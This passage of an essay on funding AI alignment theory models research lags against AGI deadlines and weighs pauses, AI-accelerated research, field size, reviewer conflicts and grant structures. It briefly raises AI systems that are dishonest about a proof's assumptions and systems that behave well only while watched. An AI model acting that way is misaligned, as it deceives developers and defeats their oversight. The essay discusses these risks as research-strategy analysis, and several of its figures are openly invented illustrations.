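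Lifland and colleagues worry most about what happens once a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher. They think companies are not on track to align one, and that it could design successors in which its faults persist or get worse. On this view, the deadline for alignment research falls at that milestone or earlier. The danger has little to do with whether the system costs less than five times as much as a human, which matters for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

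The deadline could also come later than AGI. If the first very capable systems are flawed but correctable, developers could use a theory finished in 2035 to build the systems of 2036. A funder therefore needs to know the last date at which a result could change something important. No public forecast estimates that date, so the dates in the table are rough substitutes.

### The chance that a result comes in time

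A simple model shows how much the deadline matters. Let *m* be the median payoff lag and *d* the median time from now until the deadline. Suppose both are exponentially distributed, which means that each event has the same chance of happening in any year, provided it has not happened yet. The yearly rate is (ln 2)/*m* for the result and (ln 2)/*d* for the deadline. The chance that the result comes first is its share of the combined rate:

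(1/*m*) ÷ (1/*m* + 1/*d*) = *d*/(*m* + *d*)

Here *m* is 15 years. This figure is invented, though it lies between the average of six years for direct links from papers to patents and the 20 years within which indirect links typically appeared. The table compares this case with a lag of exactly 15 years, for which the chance is 2^(−15/*d*).

| Median time to the deadline | Chance in time, lag with a median of 15 years | Chance in time, lag of exactly 15 years |
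|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 0.003% |
| 4 years | 21% | 7% |
| 10 years | 40% | 35% |
| 24 years | 62% | 65% |

The first row uses the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 as the deadline, and the last uses the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050. If the lag is variable, the chance of meeting the deadline is about ten times lower for 2027 than for 2050. A funder's uncertainty about whether a theory applies to real systems at all could easily be as large as that difference.

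Whether the research lag is variable or fixed matters a great deal when the deadline is near and very little when it is distant, because research with a variable lag sometimes finishes early. A variable lag with a median of 15 years still gives a 17% chance of a result within four years. When the deadline has a median of four years, about two-thirds of the results that arrive before it do so in the first five years.

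A funder with short timelines should therefore ask about the chance of an early result, because the average lag can be misleading. Suppose one programme always delivers after exactly 15 years, while another has a 20% chance of delivering after two years and otherwise takes 40. The second takes about 32 years on average. But if the median time to the deadline is four years, the second programme has a 14% chance of delivering in time, compared with 7% for the first. If the median is 24 years, the first programme has the better chance, at 65% compared with 44%.

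When choosing a programme, the funder can ask which partial result could be ready in two years and what a developer would do differently if it existed. The funder can do this without making renewal depend on the result, so theorists don't have to switch to safer problems.

The formula overstates theory's chances by giving a new grant the same chance of producing a usable result in its first month as in any later month. If proving, checking and adopting a result always took at least two years on top of the variable lag, the 21% would fall to 15%, the 62% to 58%, and the 6% for the shortest timeline to below 2%. The model also treats the deadline as a sharp date and assumes that the lag and the deadline are independent. If the same AI progress shortens both, as it well might, the figures in the table would need to change.

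### Betting on longer timelines

Someone who expects advanced AI soon can still defend theory on the grounds that it has its best chance if AI comes late. Suppose a funder gives a 60% chance to a deadline in two years, 25% to one in ten years and 15% to one in 30 years. These probabilities are also invented, and the median lag is again 15 years.

| Years to the deadline | Funder's probability | Chance of a result in time | Contribution, in percentage points |
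|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 9% | 5.3 |
| 10 | 25% | 37% | 9.3 |
| 30 | 15% | 75% | 11.3 |

Theory's overall chance is about 26%, and more than two-fifths of that comes from the 30-year deadline, even though it is the least likely. Anyone who used only this funder's median deadline of two years would put theory's chance at 9% and might dismiss it.

The argument is weaker as a reason to spend the money now. If AI is 30 years away, starting the same research three years later lowers its chance of being ready in time only from 75% to 71%. Over all three deadlines, a three-year wait lowers the chance from about 26% to 18%, and nearly two-thirds of that loss comes from the two-year deadline. Short timelines therefore account for most of the urgency in this example, even though most of theory's value depends on long ones.

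Delaying research does more harm if the work depends on people who would leave in the meantime. A theorist who takes a job at an AI company this year may not come back in 2029, and a replacement could need years to reach the same level. Someone who expects long timelines still has a good reason to keep a few capable people working on theory, even if expanding the field can wait.

This way of thinking also makes old judgments about timing less decisive. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. A funder could agree and still pay for some theory because transformative AI might take longer. But each sign of faster progress should make long timelines less likely, and so make that funding less valuable.

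### Pauses and agreed slowdowns

The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a pause could move the deadline past the dates they give. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and MIRI now seeks an international agreement too.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. He considers a complete halt impractical and undesirable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown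 in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

Delays of this size do little for a 15-year research programme. If the median time to the deadline is one year, a six-week delay raises the programme's chance of producing a result in time from 6.2% to 6.7%. Four 90-day waits, one after each of four model generations, would add about a year and raise the chance to roughly 10%. A ten-year pause would raise it to 41%. These figures assume that the delay stops all progress towards the deadline, but Anthropic's delay does not, because smaller-scale research continues.

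Outsiders also can't easily tell how real a delay is. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The article accepts that something probably did move, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

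A longer pause would need several companies to act together, and probably several countries. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that American antitrust law could treat an agreement among laboratories to slow down as rivals restricting output, so the laboratories may need government participation or an exemption from Congress. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to help develop tools for controlling the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not ask for a pause, and that the signatories disagree about what the tools should be. The US government's agreement with the companies includes dates, but the ones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) are for audits,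 board committees and internal controls.

A funder of theory should therefore give some weight to the possibility of a long pause but not count on one. ARIA reduced its reliance on international agreement when it redirected Safeguarded AI. Theory and a pause could still each make the other more valuable, because a pause helps only if people use the time, and it would be hard to assemble a field of theorists after the pause had begun.

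### Shortening the lag with AI

AI could also speed up the research itself. The clearest gains so far are on work that a computer can check easily. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will complete, about half the time, some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. It limits this prediction to tasks that are easy to verify and need little new thinking, and expects a 90% success rate only on those that would take a person hours or days.

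Formal mathematics partly fits this description. If someone states a theorem in a language that a computer can read, software can check a proposed proof line by line, and an AI system can keep trying until one passes. Finding a proof may still require new ideas, but nobody has to trust the system that found it. But proving the theorem is only part of the lag. Developing logical induction first required finding a criterion worth satisfying, and a proof checker could not have determined whether the criterion was good or whether developers would ever need it.

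Suppose a 15-year lag consists of five years of proving results and ten years of choosing questions, testing relevance and persuading developers to use the answer. If AI makes the proving ten times as fast, the lag falls only to 10.5 years. With a median of four years to the deadline, the chance that the research is used in time rises from 7% to 16%. It reaches 39% if the other ten years also shrink to five. The slower stages therefore matter more to a funder once AI has sped up the proofs.

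METR's report contains a similar warning about individual gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), Anthropic employees said their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress on benchmarks had roughly doubled. METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, something else could still hold up the whole project while people finished their own tasks much faster.

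There is some evidence that AI systems are getting better at choosing what to work on. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched expert humans in "research taste". Those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, which a theorist trying to define agency doesn't have. The results weaken the claim that only humans can choose good questions, but they provide little evidence about how well AI would choose them in a subject where experts still disagree about what counts as progress.

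Better AI also brings the deadline closer. If it halves both the payoff lag and the time to the deadline, the chance of a result in time stays at 21%, since 4/(15 + 4) = 2/(7.5 + 2). AI improves that chance only if it speeds up theory more than it speeds up work on more capable systems. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment, so the system that speeds up alignment research would also bring the deadline closer.

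Developers can score capabilities work quickly, for example by whether a model passes more tests, which gives it an advantage over alignment work. Halstead suggests that alignment might sometimes keep up, because poor judgment and poor alignment already make AI systems less useful as programmers. If judgment and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, they could hold back the automation of coding. Companies would then have a commercial reason to work on alignment, and alignment researchers would have more time. But companies would probably want practical fixes for faults they can see, which may do nothing about a system that behaves well only because someone is checking.

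### Questions for automated researchers

Perhaps theorists could help even if their theories are unfinished by the deadline, by giving automated researchers well-posed questions. They would need to define the terms, state what a useful theorem would have to prove, and explain which assumptions need testing. Shannon's capacity formula gave engineers a target that they took 45 years to approach. If someone sets a target for automated researchers, they might make comparable progress much faster.

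Theorists could shorten a long project by writing the questions and leaving AI systems to answer them. A theorist who needs two years to write a good set of questions has a 25% chance of finishing in time if the median time to the deadline is one year, and a 71% chance if it is four years. Both chances are far better than those of a theory that takes 15 years to develop, but the questions are useful only if AI systems then answer them and developers use the answers.

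The hardest part is knowing which of an AI system's claims to trust. A developer can accept a machine-checked proof even from a system with bad intentions, because the check doesn't depend on those intentions. But the check doesn't cover whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the system's successor, so the developer has to test any such claim another way. In the earlier example of a model that fails only when two conditions hold together, an AI system could prove the calculation correctly but be wrong or dishonest about whether the conditions are independent. Human theorists could help by choosing questions whose assumptions other people can test.

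Theorists may also have no way to get their questions to automated researchers if they work outside the first companies to have them, because those companies will decide what the automated researchers work on. A funder who finds this argument convincing should care whether its theorists talk to people inside AI companies, and whether they write in a form that others could give to an automated researcher.

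### Waiting for cheaper research, or paying for experiments

If AI will soon do theory cheaply, funders could save their money until then. In the example with three possible deadlines, waiting three years lowers the chance of a result in time from 26% to 18%. If doubling the research doubles the chance of success, waiting is still better if the price of theory falls by about a third in those three years, so that the same money buys about 1.5 times as much research.

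For work that AI can do well, such a fall seems quite likely, so the case for saving is stronger than advocates of theory might expect. The case is weaker for choosing questions and judging relevance, which could remain scarce and expensive. A funder also needs people who understand the subject if it wants to spend a large sum well later. Saving everything might lose those people, while paying a few theorists now would use little of the budget. And if a deadline comes within two years, the saved money will have bought nothing.

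Experiments on current models are the other main alternative to theory. Suppose their median lag is two years and theory's is 15. If the median time to the deadline is one year, the formula gives experiments a 33% chance of being in time, more than five times the figure for theory. The ratio falls to about three with four years and to 1.5 with 24. For theory to be equally good value, a theoretical result that arrives in time would have to be worth more than a timely experimental one by the same ratio, assuming that both are equally likely to succeed and cost the same.

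The earlier example of a researcher choosing between methods had the same pattern, since the unproven method was worth trying only with at least three periods left. Theory could still overcome the ratio of five. Experimental results from today's models may not apply to systems far beyond human ability, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its 2025 call for research that existing techniques may fail there. If only one in ten experimental results carried over to those systems, and half of the theoretical ones did, theory would make up almost all of the difference. Nobody has measured either share, and with timelines this short a funder would want some evidence that the theory applies to real systems before relying on such an advantage.

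## What a small field does to review and to spreading bets

The size of the field limits how many attempts theorists can make before a deadline. Science funders usually deal with uncertain research by paying for many projects and having experts with no stake in the outcome choose them. Both are hard in a field of a few dozen people.

### Counting the theorists

In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese counts 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, at 68 organisations. He found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate their staff. Three of the active organisations work on agent foundations and have eight people in total, and ARC has four more. On this count, theorists are about 2% of the field. McAleese leaves MIRI's ten researchers out of the total because he considers its technical work to have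 ended in 2024.

These figures are rough. Apart Research appears on the list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. An academic who read the analysis objected that it misses university researchers who work on safety without using the label. The analysis counts one person at ARIA, for example, although ARIA's theory strand had 22 projects, mostly at universities.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts people by research agenda. Its estimates for eight of its nine theory agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people. For the ninth, agent foundations, it names eight people but gives no estimate. Some names appear under more than one agenda, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so "a few dozen" is probably as precise as anyone can be.

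The answer also depends on who counts as working on alignment. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning AI that far exceeds human ability. It listed as exceptions ARC, probably Sequent (since renamed Resolution), parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. One reply put the number doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, because it included research on today's models.

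Arb Research names funders for only two of the nine theory agendas and gives no amounts, so the table compares the older programmes only with theory's possible sources of money. The figure for the Alignment Project assumes that its first 60 awards used the whole £27 million.

| Programme | Number supported | Money |
|---|---|---|
| HHMI investigators | At least 76 appointed in 1993–1995 | About $1.6 million a year each, on recent terms |
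| NSF mathematics | 400–600 awards expected under the 2026 call | $333,000–$500,000 an award on average, for up to five years |
| AISI's Alignment Project, all kinds of alignment research | 60 awards so far | At most £450,000 an award on average |
| Long-Term Future Fund, all subjects | More than 820 grants since 2017 | About $43,000 a grant on average |

In three years, HHMI appointed more people than the upper end of Arb Research's range for the number working on eight theory agendas. If mathematicians' proposals are funded at their NSF directorate's 27% rate, the 2026 call will attract about 1,500 to 2,200 applications, so reviewers will have many to compare.

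### Thirty attempts and three hundred

Suppose each attempt at a useful theory has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so a funder needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

Now suppose all the attempts depend on one assumption, which is 50% likely to be true. If it is true, each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, and if it is false, they all fail. Each attempt still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success in n attempts is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ). The table also includes an intermediate case, with the attempts split into five equal groups that each depend on a separate assumption.

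| | 30 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 26% | 95% |
| Five groups, each with its own assumption | 25% | 89% |
| One assumption for all | 23% | 50% |

Shared assumptions do much less damage in a small field than in a large one. With thirty attempts, making them all independent raises the chance of success only from 23% to 26%, while doubling their number would raise it to 45%. A funder of alignment theory should therefore focus first on increasing the number of attempts, and give variety more weight as the field grows.

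A theorist can make more than one attempt. If thirty people each try a new idea every two years, they make 150 attempts in a decade, which would give a 78% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. If the deadline were four years away, they would have time for only 60 attempts, and the chance would fall to 45%. The 1% chance per attempt is also invented. If the true chance were 0.1%, even 300 independent attempts would give only a 26% chance of a success.

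### Assumptions that theorists share

Arb Research classifies agendas by how difficult their proponents expect alignment to be. All nine theory agendas are designed for a pessimistic or worst case, whereas many experimental ones are designed for an average case. If ordinary methods are good enough, developers won't need any of the nine.

Events have already counted against another common assumption. A participant in the debate on *PSA* recalled that five years earlier people had expected AGI to require fundamental insights into intelligence, and had hoped the same insights would explain how to steer it. Developers have made great progress by using more data and computing power. But another participant replied that many theorists had long believed language models could lead to AGI, and that ARC intends its methods for such models. The success of language models weakened the case for agent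 foundations much more than the case for ARC, so the two were at least partly separate bets.

Some agendas rely on opposite expectations. Researchers working on what Arb Research calls "high-actuation spaces" think later AI may run on a very different kind of computation, and that tools for inspecting today's networks would then stop working. ARC's methods depend on having neural networks to inspect. AISI's theorists suspect that full formal verification is too hard, and try to prove that a safety process would work given unlimited resources. A funder who backed all of these would have some protection against being wrong about the future of AI.

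The research agendas overlap more in people than in ideas. Abram Demski is the only person Arb Research names for research on whether self-modifying agents keep their goals, and he also appears under agent foundations. John Wentworth and David Lorell also appear under two agendas. My five-group case is probably closer to the truth than either extreme, although nobody can measure this precisely.

Large institutes could narrow the range of bets again. Sequent launched with a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail". The same management oversees them all and believes that AI can automate much of the research. After Sequent became Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invited applications from theorists who agree on the need to move quickly. That makes sense for an organisation with short timelines, but a funder still needs to support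 theorists who disagree.

### Finding a disinterested reviewer

A mathematics funder can usually find someone who understands a proposal and has never worked with its author. Arb Research estimates that three people work on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, so anyone who works on it full-time is either the applicant or a colleague. Theorists who work on related agendas could comment, but they often want money from the same funders.

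The review also lists published criticisms of each agenda, which gives some idea of how many people have examined the theory closely without being committed to it. It lists none for four of the nine agendas. The only critique it lists of AISI's work on proofs in the limit is by AISI's own team. Every criticism listed for ARC's agenda and for Kosoy's is by one critic, Matolcsi. Two hours of searching will have missed some criticism, but funders evidently have few independent experts to call on.

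The best judges of alignment theory often have theories of their own. Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's work in 2016, and *PSA* describes ARC's programme as a research bet of his. This did MIRI no obvious harm, since he tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. AISI has a similar double role today, as it pursues its own alignment theory and funds other people's.

A funder could exclude everyone with a conflict, but the remaining reviewers would be further from the subject. In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, distant reviewers were more generous and their rankings seemed less meaningful. The experiment also hid the authors' names. That would rarely work here, because anyone who knew the field could recognise a three-person agenda from its ideas.

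Grant staff are scarce too. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, has estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. If they divided their time according to McAleese's count of technical researchers, theory would get about one person's time. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander recalled asking why charities could not hire some of the bright young people who want such jobs. Hazell had answered that the work needed relatively senior people, with perhaps six years' experience. Such people could often be doing the research themselves.

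### When one funder decides

By one estimate, Coefficient Giving provides well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety. This concentration matters most for proposals that good judges disagree about. Suppose each funder has a 70% chance of rejecting a sound but strange proposal. The chance that five funders all reject it is only 17% if they judge it independently, but 70% if four of them follow the largest.

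When the largest funder declines a project, smaller donors may well decline it too, because they assume the funder has looked closely and found a problem. But the funder may only have been short of staff, or have avoided the subject for other reasons. Coefficient Giving reportedly does not fund some whole categories of project because of constraints on its public position. A grant can also mislead, as Open Philanthropy feared its first grant to MIRI would.

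Rejection is also harder to recover from in a small field. Most scientists turned down for NIH's Pioneer Award still pursued some of the proposed work, but they could apply to other agencies and usually had a laboratory. An alignment theorist may have only three or four places to apply, and the line of work may end if the only person pursuing it takes another job.

An unusual theory with a tiny staff can still attract several funders. Arb Research lists four for Kosoy's agenda, including Coefficient Giving, ARIA and AISI. But Kosoy has worked on it for many years, and a newcomer with an equally unusual idea would probably find it harder to attract that many.

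### The cost of a short grant

A tenured mathematician who loses a grant usually keeps their job, but a theorist without a university post may have to stop doing research. Suppose a theorist has six-month grants and an 80% chance of winning each renewal. Working for three years requires five renewals, and the chance of winning them all is 33%. With one-year grants, which require two renewals, the chance is 64%. A single three-year grant removes the risk of losing funding during those three years.

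If thirty theorists depended on six-month grants, only about ten would still be working after three years, in a field that was already too small. New people could replace those who left, but would need time to learn the subject. Short grants let a funder stop paying for bad work, but six months of theory seldom provides enough evidence to identify it reliably, so many of the people who leave will have been unlucky.

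### Why one more theorist may be worth more here

A small field is less likely to succeed than a large one, but each added researcher improves its chances more, which is a good reason to expand it. If 30 people each make an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, one more attempt raises the chance of at least one success by 0.74 percentage points. With 300 people, it adds only 0.05 points. If one success is enough, an extra theorist is therefore worth about fifteen times as much in the smaller field.

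AI safety as a whole also receives little money compared with the companies whose products it studies. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* puts the field's global funding at less than 1% of the equity money that frontier AI companies raise each year. Low funding doesn't prove that theory is a good investment, because a field can be small for good reasons. Some able people have looked at agent foundations and decided it won't help.

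Recruiting from outside the field looks quite feasible. AISI says the first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Those institutions outnumber the organisations McAleese found by about seven to one. The applications covered all kinds of alignment research, and applying for a grant is easier than changing careers, so the number of potential theorists is unknown. But Scott Aaronson, an established computer scientist, has already co-written a paper on a conjecture from ARC's agenda. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* also reports that many of one funding team's successes with large new organisations came from founders outside its immediate networks.

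Early-career recruits are plentiful. A survey of hiring in April 2026 projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships during the year, but found a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them. Established mathematicians could supervise the mathematics, though they would need help choosing problems that matter for AI.

### Would public money help or corrupt the field?

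Some people think much more money would make alignment research worse. In a forum debate about a hypothetical $100 billion a year for alignment, one theorist said he would rather have no funding than public funding. He expected the money to attract people whose projects had little to do with the real problem, until they made up more than 90% of the field. They would then set its standards, because an idea spreads when the typical researcher likes it, even if the best researchers can see that it is wrong. Politicians would defer to the recognised experts, most of whom would belong to that majority.

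His examples were psychology, where many popular findings failed to replicate, and cancer research, where drugs pass clinical trials less often than in other areas of medicine. He thought it plausible that cancer research could lose 90% of its funding and still produce about the same benefits. But cancer drugs may fail more often simply because cancer is hard to treat, which weakens the example. Cancer research at least has clinical trials to show which drugs work, and alignment has no such test.

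His critics replied that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, so it was far from having too much money. They pointed out that universities support plenty of specialised research that politicians do not understand, and that private grantmakers also rely on superficial signs of quality. One credited secure public posts for France's success in mathematics, where it has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals to the United States' 15. Another noted that machine learning makes good progress even though it is huge and largely publicly funded.

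These examples do not fully answer the objection, because French mathematicians can check each other's proofs and machine-learning researchers can test their programs. The theorist argued that people will fix the alignment problems they can see, so feedback is worst where the danger is greatest. A large field might therefore drift towards visible problems while appearing to succeed.

Suppose public money adds 300 people to a field of thirty, and only thirty of the newcomers are as good as the original group. The chance of at least one success rises from 26% to 45%. A student who picked a supervisor at random would have only an 18% chance of finding a good one, so the weaker newcomers would do some harm. But they would have to roughly halve each good researcher's chance of success to cancel the benefit. That seems possible at $100 billion a year and unlikely for a modest expansion.

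The theorist's firmest objection was that he expected much of the money to speed up work on more capable AI. Apart from this, he said, he was far less certain that public funding would do harm. A funder could reduce the risk of speeding up that work by choosing mathematics with no obvious commercial use.

Actual public funding is more than 2,000 times smaller than the sum in the debate. The Alignment Project's £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, so not all of it is public. At this size, the project mainly affects a small field by adding another funder with its own judges. At most 7.5% of first-round applicants won an award.

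### More judges and more ways in

Regranting gives a strange idea several chances. If such a proposal appeals to one regrantor in ten, and their tastes are independent, the chance that at least one of thirteen likes it is 75%. The chance is lower when regrantors know each other and read the same forums. Bad proposals also get these extra chances. Manifund's total for 2025 does not show whether its regrantors chose better than a committee would have.

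Outside reviewers work best when a funder asks them questions they can answer. The professors, for example, could answer questions about the mathematics in MIRI's papers. AISI screened applications for relevance and feasibility, among other things, and then helped the 101 shortlisted applicants explain how their work would make AI safer. This support should benefit a mathematician who does not yet know the field's vocabulary, but it may also encourage applicants to adopt AISI's own view of the problem. Screening for feasibility could also count against very speculative theory.

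A prize lets a funder judge a result without first judging the person. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for ways to make an AI system report what it knows, and paid a total of $274,000 for the best of 197 proposals. Prizes suit a clear question that someone can work on in their spare time. They are a poor substitute for a salary because a failed attempt earns the researcher nothing. ARC also still needed people who could judge the entries.

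Residencies bring newcomers into contact with people who know the field. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations. These figures cover all research topics and have no comparison group, and people keen enough to get in might have entered the field anyway. The figures suggest that a residency can add people to the field, but they don't show whether it adds good theorists.

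Funders could also pay for criticism directly. A few months' salary would let a capable mathematician study one agenda and publish the strongest case against it, and the funder would promise that the fee did not depend on the verdict. For the four theory agendas without a listed critic, a funder might learn more from this than from another round of proposals by the people already working on them.
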